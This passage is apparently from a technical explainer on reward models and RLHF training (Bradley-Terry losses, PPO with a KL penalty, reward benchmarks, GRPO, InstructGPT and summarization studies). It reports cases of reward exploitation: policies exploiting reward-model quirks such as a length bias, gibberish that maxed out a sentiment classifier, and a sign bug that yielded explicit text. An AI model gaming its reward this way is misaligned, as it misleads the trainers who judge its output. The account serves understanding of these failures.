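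With only two responses, y_w (the winner) and y_l (the loser), the same expression becomes the logistic loss that Stiennon and colleagues used:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right], \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model. If the two rewards are equal, the loss is 0.693. It falls to 0.127 if the winner's reward is higher by 2, and rises to 2.127 if the winner's reward is lower by 2. The loss keeps rising as the winner falls further behind, so a labeler's mistake on an easy pair can produce a large loss. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, which gives every choice a probability of at least 5%, so the loss cannot exceed 3.0. Neither the 2019 nor the 2020 formula includes this assumption.

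For InstructGPT's rankings, Ouyang and colleagues averaged the logistic loss over all the pairs. For one prompt with K ranked responses, that is

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{y_w \succ y_l} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Dividing by the number of pairs gives every prompt the same weight, whether the labeler ranked four responses or nine. The formula treats the pairs as independent Bradley-Terry comparisons, although pairs from the same ranking depend on one another. Among three responses with rewards 1, 0 and −1, independent comparisons would produce a cycle of preferences 12.7% of the time, but a ranking cannot contain a cycle. The average over pairs is therefore not the probability of the ranking under the Plackett-Luce model. In 2023 Zhu and colleagues analyzed how this difference affects accuracy.

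The InstructGPT team at first shuffled the pairs from all the prompts into one dataset. The reward model overfitted in a single pass, meaning that it learned the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. This happened because each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so with the pairs scattered, the network could update on the same text eight times in one pass. The team then kept all the pairs from a prompt together, so that they contributed to one update. The overfitting stopped, and accuracy on held-out comparisons improved a lot.

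This also reduced computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses the scores in all 36 pairs, whereas processing the pairs separately would require 72 scores. The conference version of the paper mentions only the reduction in computation. The best-of-four loss of 2019 did not have the problem, since its four responses enter the formula together.

### One step of training

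Suppose a reward model gives responses A, B, C and D the rewards 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6. The table shows the probability the model assigns to each response being chosen. It also shows each response's gradient of the best-of-four loss, for two possible choices by the labeler. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that response's reward increases.

| Response | Reward | Probability | Gradient if A is chosen | Gradient if D is chosen |
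|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.522 | −0.478 | 0.522 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.235 |
| C | 0 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| D | −0.6 | 0.086 | 0.086 | −0.914 |

The loss is −log 0.522 = 0.650 if the labeler picks A and 2.450 if the labeler picks D. The gradient for a losing response is its predicted probability, and the gradient for the winner is its predicted probability minus 1. Training moves each reward against its gradient, so if A wins, A's reward rises and the others fall. B's falls the most because B had the highest predicted probability of the losing responses. The correction is much larger if D wins. The gradients in each column add up to zero, so the loss doesn't push the overall level of the rewards up or down.

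If we could change the four rewards directly, subtracting the whole gradient once would raise A's probability from 0.522 to 0.678. In practice, the optimizer makes small changes to weights that the network uses for every text, so training on one choice among four summaries of a post also changes the scores of summaries nobody has compared. The model's predictions for new responses depend on these changes.

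The format of the label can even change whether a response's reward goes up or down. If the labeler had ranked the four responses A, B, C, D and we used InstructGPT's average over pairs, the gradients would be −0.114, −0.060, 0.046 and 0.128. B's reward would go up because B beat two of the three others. When the labeler only names the best response, the loss doesn't include B's wins over C and D, so B's reward goes down.

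### How many comparisons were enough

Ziegler and colleagues needed few labels to change a model's style. The policy received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from BookCorpus, a collection of books, and generated the next 24 tokens. Labelers picked the most positive and happy of four continuations for the sentiment task, and the most vividly descriptive for the other task. The starting model was GPT-2, further trained on the same books without human feedback. The team then compared the finished policies on 1,024 new excerpts by majority vote of three labelers. The table shows how often the policy trained on 5,000 choices, all collected before policy training, beat each alternative.

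| Alternative | Sentiment | Descriptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88% | 86% |
| Policy trained on 20,000 choices | 48% | 47% |
| Policy trained on 5,000 choices collected online | 50% | 48% |
| Policy trained on a review classifier's score | 77% | not tested |

Results got worse only below 5,000 labels, and using four times as many made almost no difference. Each choice contains at most 2 bits, so 5,000 choices contain at most 10,000 bits, or 1.25 kilobytes. That is far too little to teach a network how prose expresses happiness. The pretrained model must already have learned most of this, and training on the labels only had to pick it out. Ziegler's team suggests the same explanation for the style tasks, citing earlier work by Radford and colleagues in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples.

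The review classifier in the last row is a small network trained on Amazon product reviews, and its reward is the log odds that a text is a positive review. Labelers preferred the policy trained on human choices to the one trained on this reward in 77% of contexts, so a ready-made measure of positive sentiment was a poor substitute for asking people about these passages. However, the final judges came from the same company's labelers and followed the same instructions as those who supplied the training data. The researchers warn that success by this standard shows the model learned what the labelers reward, which may not be what other people want.

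They also used the classifier as a simulated labeler that always picks the continuation it scores highest. With this labeler, it took between 20,000 and 60,000 choices to do nearly as well as training directly on the classifier's score. This is consistent with the 5,000 figure because the simulated test was harder to pass. It used a smaller GPT-2 and measured how close the policy came to the best it could do on a known reward, while the human test only measured which of two policies people preferred.

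Ziegler's team tried several times to train the reward model and the policy as a single network with two outputs, since both begin as copies of the same language model. This would have saved computation, and what the network learned from writing millions of responses might have helped it evaluate them more accurately. The attempts failed because there were too few labels. The team had at most 60,000 labels for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy, about 33 times as many. Training both together would have required many passes over the labels, and the reward model would have overfitted.

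### Accuracy by data and model size

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much reward models for summaries, which are harder to judge than mood, improve with more comparisons and larger models. They trained models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. They measured accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the model scored the labeler's choice higher. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons gains a little over 3 points, and going from the smallest model to the largest gains about 11. A larger model also requires no extra labeling, so a team with a fixed labeling budget had good reason to increase model size first.

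These accuracies can't approach 100%, because people disagree. On pairs of summaries from a small supervised model, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers 70.8% of the time, and labelers agreed with one another 68.6% of the time. On pairs from a policy already trained with human feedback, the figures were 62.3% and 60.4%. The reward model thus predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did, although the majority view of several labelers was usually a better predictor. The model also nearly matched labelers on news articles, which it had never trained on, agreeing with them 66.5% of the time when they agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

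The model may have judged summaries for different reasons than people did, so the team tested it on pairs built so that the better summary was known. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter model preferred the original 97% of the time, so it was not just matching words. When labelers improved a summary by making it longer, the model preferred the new version 89.2% of the time, about as often as people did (88.6%). When the improvement made the summary shorter, people preferred it 76.2% of the time and the model only 66.0%, which showed that the model was biased toward longer summaries.

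The larger model also made odder mistakes. It scored a post's title higher than the same title printed twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the 1.3-billion-parameter model. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, the smaller model usually scored a summary higher when "What should I do?" was added to the end. It had probably learned this from the training data, since more than half of the posts came from a relationship forum where people often ask that question. Such errors hardly affect average accuracy, but a policy trained to maximize the score can exploit them.

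A reward model also has to predict the choices of people outside the group that labeled its data. In an experiment for InstructGPT, reward models trained on comparisons from four of five groups of labelers predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for labelers in the training groups. The drop in accuracy is small, though all five groups worked for the same project.

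### Benchmarks for reward models

Each of these teams tested its reward models on its own held-out labels, so nobody could compare models across projects. *RewardBench* (2024) provided a shared test of chat, reasoning and safety prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. Other benchmarks soon followed, including three listed in *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of learning from rewards. RM-Bench checks whether a model's scores respond to subtle changes in content but not to differences in style, RMB covers 49 real-world scenarios, and AceMath-RewardBench tests whether a model can identify correct solutions in mathematics.

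Leading models were soon scoring very high on RewardBench, so *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test of 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. The test returns to the 2019 format of four responses per prompt. The model must score the right one highest, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. Models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The best average among the leading models of mid-2025 was 84.1%, by a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with only 8 billion parameters. It did worst on precise instructions, such as writing an answer without the letter "u", where it scored 66.3%.

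In one of the test's six parts, each question has several right answers. If the prompt is to name a color of the rainbow, for example, all seven colors are right, so a good reward model should score each of them above every wrong answer without strongly preferring one. The score for this part depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Scores for the other parts depend only on which response the model ranks first.

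The standard of correctness has changed since 2020. Stiennon's team counted a prediction as right if it matched a labeler's preference. Malik's team wanted answers that don't depend on taste, so they used programs to check whether a response followed its instructions, had two language models judge factual accuracy, and verified the mathematics by hand. A high score shows that a reward model can recognize good answers to such questions, but not how well it predicts what people like when no answer is correct.

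Malik and colleagues also trained dozens of reward models under controlled conditions. The choice of starting model mattered a great deal. In mathematics, reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat those built on Llama models with 70 billion, in line with Qwen's own strength in the subject. They also questioned making only one pass over the comparisons, which the OpenAI teams had done to avoid overfitting, since eight of their eighteen best models were trained with two.

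Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026, including to test judges that don't output a reward. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) has language models read the four responses in shuffled order, sometimes with written guidance on how to evaluate them, and name the best. It leaves out the questions with several right answers because they don't fit this format, along with the only part of the test that measures the size of the gaps between scores.

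### Does accuracy predict a good policy?

A reward model is useful only if training against it produces a better policy, and evidence is mixed on whether its accuracy predicts this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues tested two uses of a reward model, with different results. One was best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one, with no further training. They had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each question in seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the responses they chose.

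They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO. The worst reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% on the benchmark led to about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different language model from the policy's, or trained on a different kind of prompt. These gave much worse results, and some of them barely improved the policy despite having top benchmark scores.

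Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a mathematical reason for this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on the gaps between them. It makes a response more likely if its reward is above the average for that prompt and less likely if it is below. If all the responses that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same reward, there is little to push on. The relevant quantity is the reward variance for a prompt under the policy:

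$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\left[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\right]$$

Suppose a policy writes one of two responses with equal probability. One reward model gives them rewards of 1 and −1, so the variance of the reward is 1. Another gives them 0.1 and −0.1, so the variance is 0.01. Both models rank the responses identically, so they are equally accurate. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the average variance over the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3. If that average is 100 times smaller, the minimum time is about 4.6 times longer, other things being equal.

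The problem arises when a reward model uses most of its range of scores on responses the policy almost never writes, for instance to separate gibberish from prose, and gives nearly equal scores to everything else. Multiplying all the rewards by ten doesn't solve this, since researchers normally put reward models on a common scale anyway.

They also prove that for any starting policy there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which progress is arbitrarily slow, and an almost entirely inaccurate one with which it is much faster. The inaccurate model gives a high reward to a single good response and ranks nearly everything else wrongly, but the policy quickly learns to produce that response. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response, which no language model has. It shows that accuracy alone can't guarantee fast progress,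 but not how often the problem occurs.

Their experiments test that more directly. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five new ones on its preferences, varying the share of comparisons that were between the policy's own responses. They made a sixth by shrinking the true reward's gaps between responses while keeping the order. Then they trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against each. The sixth reward model was 100% accurate, but training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on models that were accurate about two thirds of the time. For the first couple of epochs, even training on the true reward was slower than training on some of the imperfect models. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with a combination of variance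 and accuracy.

The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, because the correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. With longer training, the imperfect reward models stopped raising the true reward sooner, and could even lower it. In a test with publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

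The most useful result for choosing a reward model may be that its measured accuracy depends on whose responses it is tested on. Among the five trained models, the one that had seen no responses from the policy was the most accurate on responses from a standard dataset (76.2%) and the least accurate on the policy's own (58.7%). The one trained only on the policy's responses was the least accurate on the standard dataset (63.0%) and the most accurate on the policy's responses (66.0%). Choosing by a benchmark of other models' responses would therefore have led to the wrong model. Based on their PPO runs, Malik and colleagues similarly advise against downloading the top model on the leaderboard for reinforcement learning, and recommend using its training recipe to build a reward model from the same language model as the policy.

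## How the language model is trained against the reward

After fitting a reward model, a team can train the policy without collecting more human labels. But the reward model's scores are unreliable for text unlike anything the labelers judged, so training has to raise the score while keeping the policy close to the language model it started from.

### The penalized reward

Ziegler and colleagues did this by training the policy on a modified reward:

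$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The second term, averaged over the policy's own responses, is β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. If β is 0.1 and training has made a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference policy, the response's reward falls by 0.23. A response that has become less likely gets a small bonus.

The penalty has two parts, −β log π and +β log ρ. The first is an entropy bonus, which is larger for responses the policy rarely gives and so rewards variety. The second rewards text to which the reference policy assigns high probability. Ziegler and colleagues wanted the penalty to provide the entropy bonus and to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. Theorists later connected the second purpose with pessimism about poorly known responses. In the style tasks, the penalty was also part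 of the task, because labelers judged only how cheerful or descriptive a passage was and the team relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues add that the entropy bonus discourages the policy from giving much the same response every time.

The 2019 team also tried training without the penalty, with the Amazon review classifier's score as the reward. The policy continued a passage about a woman's love with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" and gave the same continuation to two unrelated passages. When they added only an entropy bonus, the output varied more but was still gibberish. Both policies had an average score of about +8, which means the classifier gave their output a 99.97% chance of being a positive review. To keep the text readable, the policy therefore needed the term that ties it to the reference model as well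 as variety.

### One iteration of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO for simulated robots and video games. Simpler policy gradient methods make one update per batch of experience and then discard it, because repeated updates on the same data often change the policy so much that they ruin it. PPO limits the incentive for large changes, so it can use each batch several times. When PPO is applied to text, each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. One iteration goes as follows.

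1. Sample. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch. Ziegler's team used batches of 1,024 for the style tasks and 512 for summaries.
2. Score. The reward model scores each complete response. The log ratio for a whole text is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues charged the KL penalty token by token, while the reward model's score counts only at the end.
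3. Estimate advantages. A value network predicts, from the text so far, how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is an estimate of how much better things went than the network predicted before that token.
4. Update. The algorithm raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, usually in several passes over the batch.

In step 2, Ziegler's team also gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation with no period between its 16th and 24th tokens. This hand-written rule kept the policy writing text that could pass for a finished sentence.

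If R_t is the reward received at token t and V(s_t) is the value network's prediction just before it, the advantage is

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots, \qquad \delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose a response has three tokens and a final reward of 1, and ignore the penalty. The value network predicts 0.2 before the first token, 0.5 after it and 0.4 after the second. The δs are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6. With λ = 0.95, the value Stiennon and colleagues used, the advantages are 0.75, 0.47 and 0.60. The second token lowered the prediction, but it still gets a positive advantage because the response turned out better than predicted. With λ = 0, the second token's advantage would be −0.1. Raising λ shifts weight from the value network's predictions to the actual outcome, which is noisier.

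The update maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(w_t \hat{A}_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

where w_t is the token's probability under the policy being updated, divided by its probability when the batch was written. Take ε = 0.2 and a token that had a probability of 0.10. If its advantage is positive, the objective grows until the probability reaches 0.12 and is flat beyond that. If its advantage is negative, there is nothing to gain from pushing the probability below 0.08. The minimum matters when the policy has moved the wrong way. If changes made for other tokens have raised a bad token's probability to 0.15, the unclipped term is the smaller one, so the gradient still pulls the probability down.

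The clip and the KL penalty both limit changes to the policy, but only the KL penalty measures the distance from the reference policy. The clip compares the policy with the version that generated the current batch, and the comparison starts again with each new batch. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each of 20 batches, the token would end up 38 times as likely without the clip ever taking effect.

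Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Updates with no limit averaged −0.39, mostly because they did much worse than random on one task. Penalizing the KL divergence between successive policies averaged at most 0.74. The results were closer on 49 Atari games. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games, but ACER, a more complicated algorithm, scored highest at the end of training in 28. The policies in the robotics tests had only two layers of 64 units, so these results are weak evidence about language models. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless kept ε at 0.2 for a network with 175 billion parameters.

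A full run repeats the iteration many times. Ziegler's style runs used 2 million responses, in about 1,950 batches, with four updates on each batch. InstructGPT's runs were shorter, with 256,000 responses to about 31,000 different prompts, or roughly eight per prompt.

### A separate value network

In the 2019 work, the value function shared its parameters with the policy. This saves memory, but the value function isn't initially trained to predict rewards, and the large updates needed to correct it also change the policy's parameters. Stiennon and colleagues found that these updates could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training. They used a separate network for the value function and initialized it from the reward model, which was already trained to score complete summaries. The value function then had to learn to predict that score from unfinished summaries. In a direct comparison,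 the policy with a separate value network reached a clearly higher reward.

Training now needed four large networks instead of three. It updated the policy and the value network and kept the reward model and reference policy fixed. In the 2020 work all four were the same size, and training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues saved memory by using a 6-billion-parameter value network with every policy, including the largest.

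### The best possible policy

PPO searches for a good policy by trial and error, but the penalized reward also has an exact optimum that we can write down. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] + β log Z(x). Putting this into the penalized reward makes ρ cancel, and the average over the policy's responses to a prompt becomes

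$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*)$$

Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree. So the best policy is π\*, which weights each response's reference probability by the exponential of the response's reward divided by β.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, a worse one with reward 0 and a better one with reward 1, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. At β = 1, the better response has a weight of 0.1 × e ≈ 0.272 and the worse one has a weight of 0.9, so the better response's probability is 0.23. At β = 0.25, the better response's weight rises to 0.1 × e⁴ ≈ 5.46 and its probability to 0.86.

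| Policy | Probability of better response | KL (nats) | Penalized reward at β = 1 | Penalized reward at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Optimum for β = 1 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Optimum for β = 0.25 | 0.86 | 1.58 | −0.73 | 0.46 |
| Always the better response | 1.00 | 2.30 | −1.30 | 0.42 |

Even at β = 0.25, a policy that always gives the better response scores lower than one that gives it 86% of the time. The optimal policy keeps some of the reference policy's tendencies, including bad ones, unless the reward gap is large compared with β.

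Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt changes Z(x) by the same factor as every weight, so π\* stays the same. Comparisons can't determine that constant, and the formula shows that the policy doesn't need it. The scale of the rewards does matter, since doubling them has the same effect as halving β. We therefore can't compare values of β across projects. Ziegler's team used 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for TL;DR, Stiennon's used 0.05 and Ouyang's used 0.02, but only Ziegler's rescaled the rewards to a variance of 1. (Rafailov and colleagues later built direct preference optimization on the rearranged formula for r.)

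### Adjusting the penalty during training

Choosing β sets the price of drift but not how far the policy will go. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they chose the divergence instead and let a controller adjust β:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \rho) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

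If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The controller clips this to 0.2 and raises β by 2%. At 6.6 nats the error is 0.1 and β rises by 1%. Because each adjustment is at most 2%, doubling β takes about 35 of them, and one odd batch has little effect. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues had tried a blunter rule, which doubled or halved β whenever the divergence differed from its target by more than a factor of 1.5. Their rule controlled the size of each policy update, whereas the 2019 controller controls the total distance from the reference policy.

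The team aimed for 6 nats on the descriptiveness task and 10 on the sentiment task. At 10 nats, a typical 24-token continuation is about 22,000 times as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy, an average factor of about 1.5 per token.

### A test with a known reward

When people supply the labels, nobody can tell whether a disappointing policy comes from a poor reward model or from poor optimization. The mock sentiment experiment separated the two because the true reward, the review classifier's score, was known. Training on 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's choices worked nearly as well as training on the score itself. In these runs, which had a target of 8 nats, Ziegler and colleagues found that the policy sometimes learned faster early in training from a reward model than from the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had seen the same effect in their experiments.

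They also compared their policies with the theoretical optimum, π\*. Z(x) sums over too many continuations to compute exactly, so they drew a large number from the reference policy and weighted each by exp(reward/β). This gives the reward that π\* would achieve at a given divergence. After training on 2 million continuations, as in the main experiments, the policies still earned well below that reward, though longer training closed most of the gap. These policies were trained with PPO on a known reward, so the shortfall came from the optimization. Results proved for π\* therefore describe a policy that the main 2019 runs probably didn't reach.

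The check works only when the optimal policy's divergence from the reference policy is modest. At a divergence of k nats, the optimal policy concentrates on continuations that the reference policy produces roughly once every eᵏ attempts. That is about 3,000 attempts at 8 nats and nearly 500 million at 20.

### The night the signs were reversed

During the sentiment experiments, a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was learning to produce what labelers liked least. Ziegler and colleagues say that this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The two reversals probably canceled for the penalty. Reversing all of R would have rewarded the policy for drifting from ρ, and reversing the penalty again would have restored it. If so, the policy was moving toward an optimum with weights ρ(y|x)e^(−r/β), which is just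 as fluent as the intended optimum with weights ρ(y|x)e^(r/β).

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. Labelers kept answering the questions they were sent, and the researchers were asleep, so nobody stopped the run before it finished. The team suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories that would let any labeler halt training.

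When the reward is wrong, the KL penalty keeps the model from producing obvious gibberish, so the model produces well-written text of the wrong kind instead. In this case the text was so extreme that the error was obvious, but a subtler mistake in the reward could have produced text that passed for ordinary output.

### Choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses from the reference policy, needs no policy training. It depends only on the order of the rewards, so their scale doesn't matter and there is no β to tune. But every answer takes n times as much compute to generate.

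The resulting policy has a known distance from the reference policy, which Stiennon and colleagues give as

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula can be derived by replacing each response's reward with its rank u, the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Under the reference policy, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/n, which makes the divergence log n − (n − 1)/n.

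| n | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 3.17 |
| 2,048 | 6.63 |

The derivation assumes that ties are negligible. In the two-response example above, best-of-4 sampling returns the better response 34% of the time, and the true divergence is 0.22 nats, about a third of what the formula gives. The formula should be close for summaries, because the same text rarely comes up twice.

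With best-of-n sampling, divergence grows so slowly with n that reaching the 10 nats of the sentiment task would take about 60,000 samples per response. PPO can go much further, but it diverges more for the same benefit. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-n and PPO policies with the same average reward about equally good, although the PPO policies were further from the supervised baseline. Their paper doesn't include the data behind this comparison. If the finding holds, the same divergence doesn't correspond to the same gain in quality for the two methods, and some of PPO's drift has no effect on quality that either labelers or the reward model can detect.

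### InstructGPT's pretraining term

A policy can satisfy the penalty on its training prompts and still get worse at other things. Ouyang and colleagues saw their policies lose ground on public tests such as SQuAD and DROP, which ask questions about a passage. They therefore added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

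The new term is ordinary next-token training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. The team set the term's weight, γ, to 27.8 (this γ is not a discount factor). Each run used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses, which doubled the training time. The team named the result PPO-ptx and usually means this version by "InstructGPT".

Raising β, a simpler remedy, lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP. Measuring the divergence from the original GPT-3 instead made little difference. A likely reason is that the KL penalty is computed only on responses to the training prompts, mostly requests from OpenAI's customers, so it does not directly constrain how the network handles other text. The pretraining term does, and it removed most of the performance losses without much effect on labelers' preferences, though PPO-ptx still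 trailed GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

### What came after PPO

Malik and colleagues still used PPO in their 2025 experiments, but by then many teams had moved to simpler algorithms, most of which drop the value network. In 2024 a group at Cohere argued that a response with a single score at the end can be treated as a single action. Their method samples several responses per prompt and compares each one's reward with the average reward of the others. They reported better results than PPO on TL;DR summaries and on dialogue, using a language model instead of human judges.

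The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the best-known successor, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in the same year. GRPO also samples a group of responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the response. For rewards of 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6, the advantages are 1.45, 0.23, −0.38 and −1.30. The update still uses PPO's ratio and clip. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with GRPO, and the algorithm spread quickly after R1's release in January 2025. The results that made GRPO popular come mainly from mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so they are weaker evidence about rewards learned from human comparisons.

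The same caution applies to the KL penalty. ByteDance's 2025 recipe DAPO leaves it out, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. Omitting the penalty is safer when a program checks the answers. With a learned reward, it can lead to gibberish, as it did in 2019.

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes training without the clip, as its title indicates. The paper describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, which limits how far one update may move the policy. Clipping avoids the heavier computation that earlier methods needed to enforce such a limit.

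## From summaries to assistants, 2020 to 2022

By the end of 2019 the procedure could make a language model's prose more cheerful, but the summarizers it produced mostly copied sentences from the source. Over the next three years, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind applied it to models more than two hundred times larger, first to write summaries and then to respond to almost any customer request.

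### Reddit posts, with better labels

In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues used the same TL;DR posts as Ziegler's team. They removed duplicates and forums that outsiders would struggle to follow. They also kept only posts whose writers had included a summary of 24 to 48 tokens, which left 123,169 posts. They trained supervised models with up to 13 billion parameters to imitate those summaries, then used human comparisons to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They released a comparison dataset of 64,832 pairs.

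The main test was how often labelers preferred a model's summary to the one the post's author had written. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, while a supervised model ten times its size won 43%. These two models were not compared directly, but under the Bradley-Terry model the figures imply that labelers would prefer the smaller one's summary about 67% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy did better, beating the author's summary about 70% of the time.

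Some of this came from length, because labelers tended to like longer summaries and the trained policies wrote close to the upper limit. To control for length, the team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the labelers' choices from which model wrote each summary and the log ratio of the lengths. Setting that ratio to zero estimates the result for summaries of equal length. This adjustment lowered the policies' results by about 5 percentage points, leaving the larger one at about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

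Labelers rated the larger policy's summaries 7 out of 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the post authors' own summaries. The policy also improved on accuracy and coherence, but it improved most on coverage, or how much of the post's important information the summary included.

The team then had the models summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles, although the policies had trained only on Reddit posts.

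| Summarizer | Average length (characters) | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 127 | 4.41 |
| Pretrained only, with examples in the prompt, 6.7 billion | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7 billion | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7 billion | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries from the news sites | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11-billion-parameter Google model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |

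Training on comparisons of Reddit summaries improved the policy's news summaries, while imitating Reddit summaries didn't help at all. The policy had apparently learned something about summaries in general from the reward. Stiennon and colleagues suggest that it would have scored higher if it had written more, since its longer summaries got better ratings. This is plausible, but it is an extrapolation because few of the policy's summaries were close to 300 characters.

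ROUGE would not have detected the improvement. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time when both summaries in a pair came from a supervised model, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the feedback policy.

The study left open whether comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations. Labelers had spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, but the supervised models learned from the quick summaries Reddit users had added to the end of their posts. A fair baseline would have learned from summaries that the same labelers wrote in the same number of hours, but Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford to collect them.

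As in 2019, the project's own labelers judged the results, and the researchers had decided what made a summary good. Reddit users might have defined a good summary differently, especially since about two thirds of the posts were about relationships, where readers might well want different things from a summary.

### Books that the labelers hadn't read

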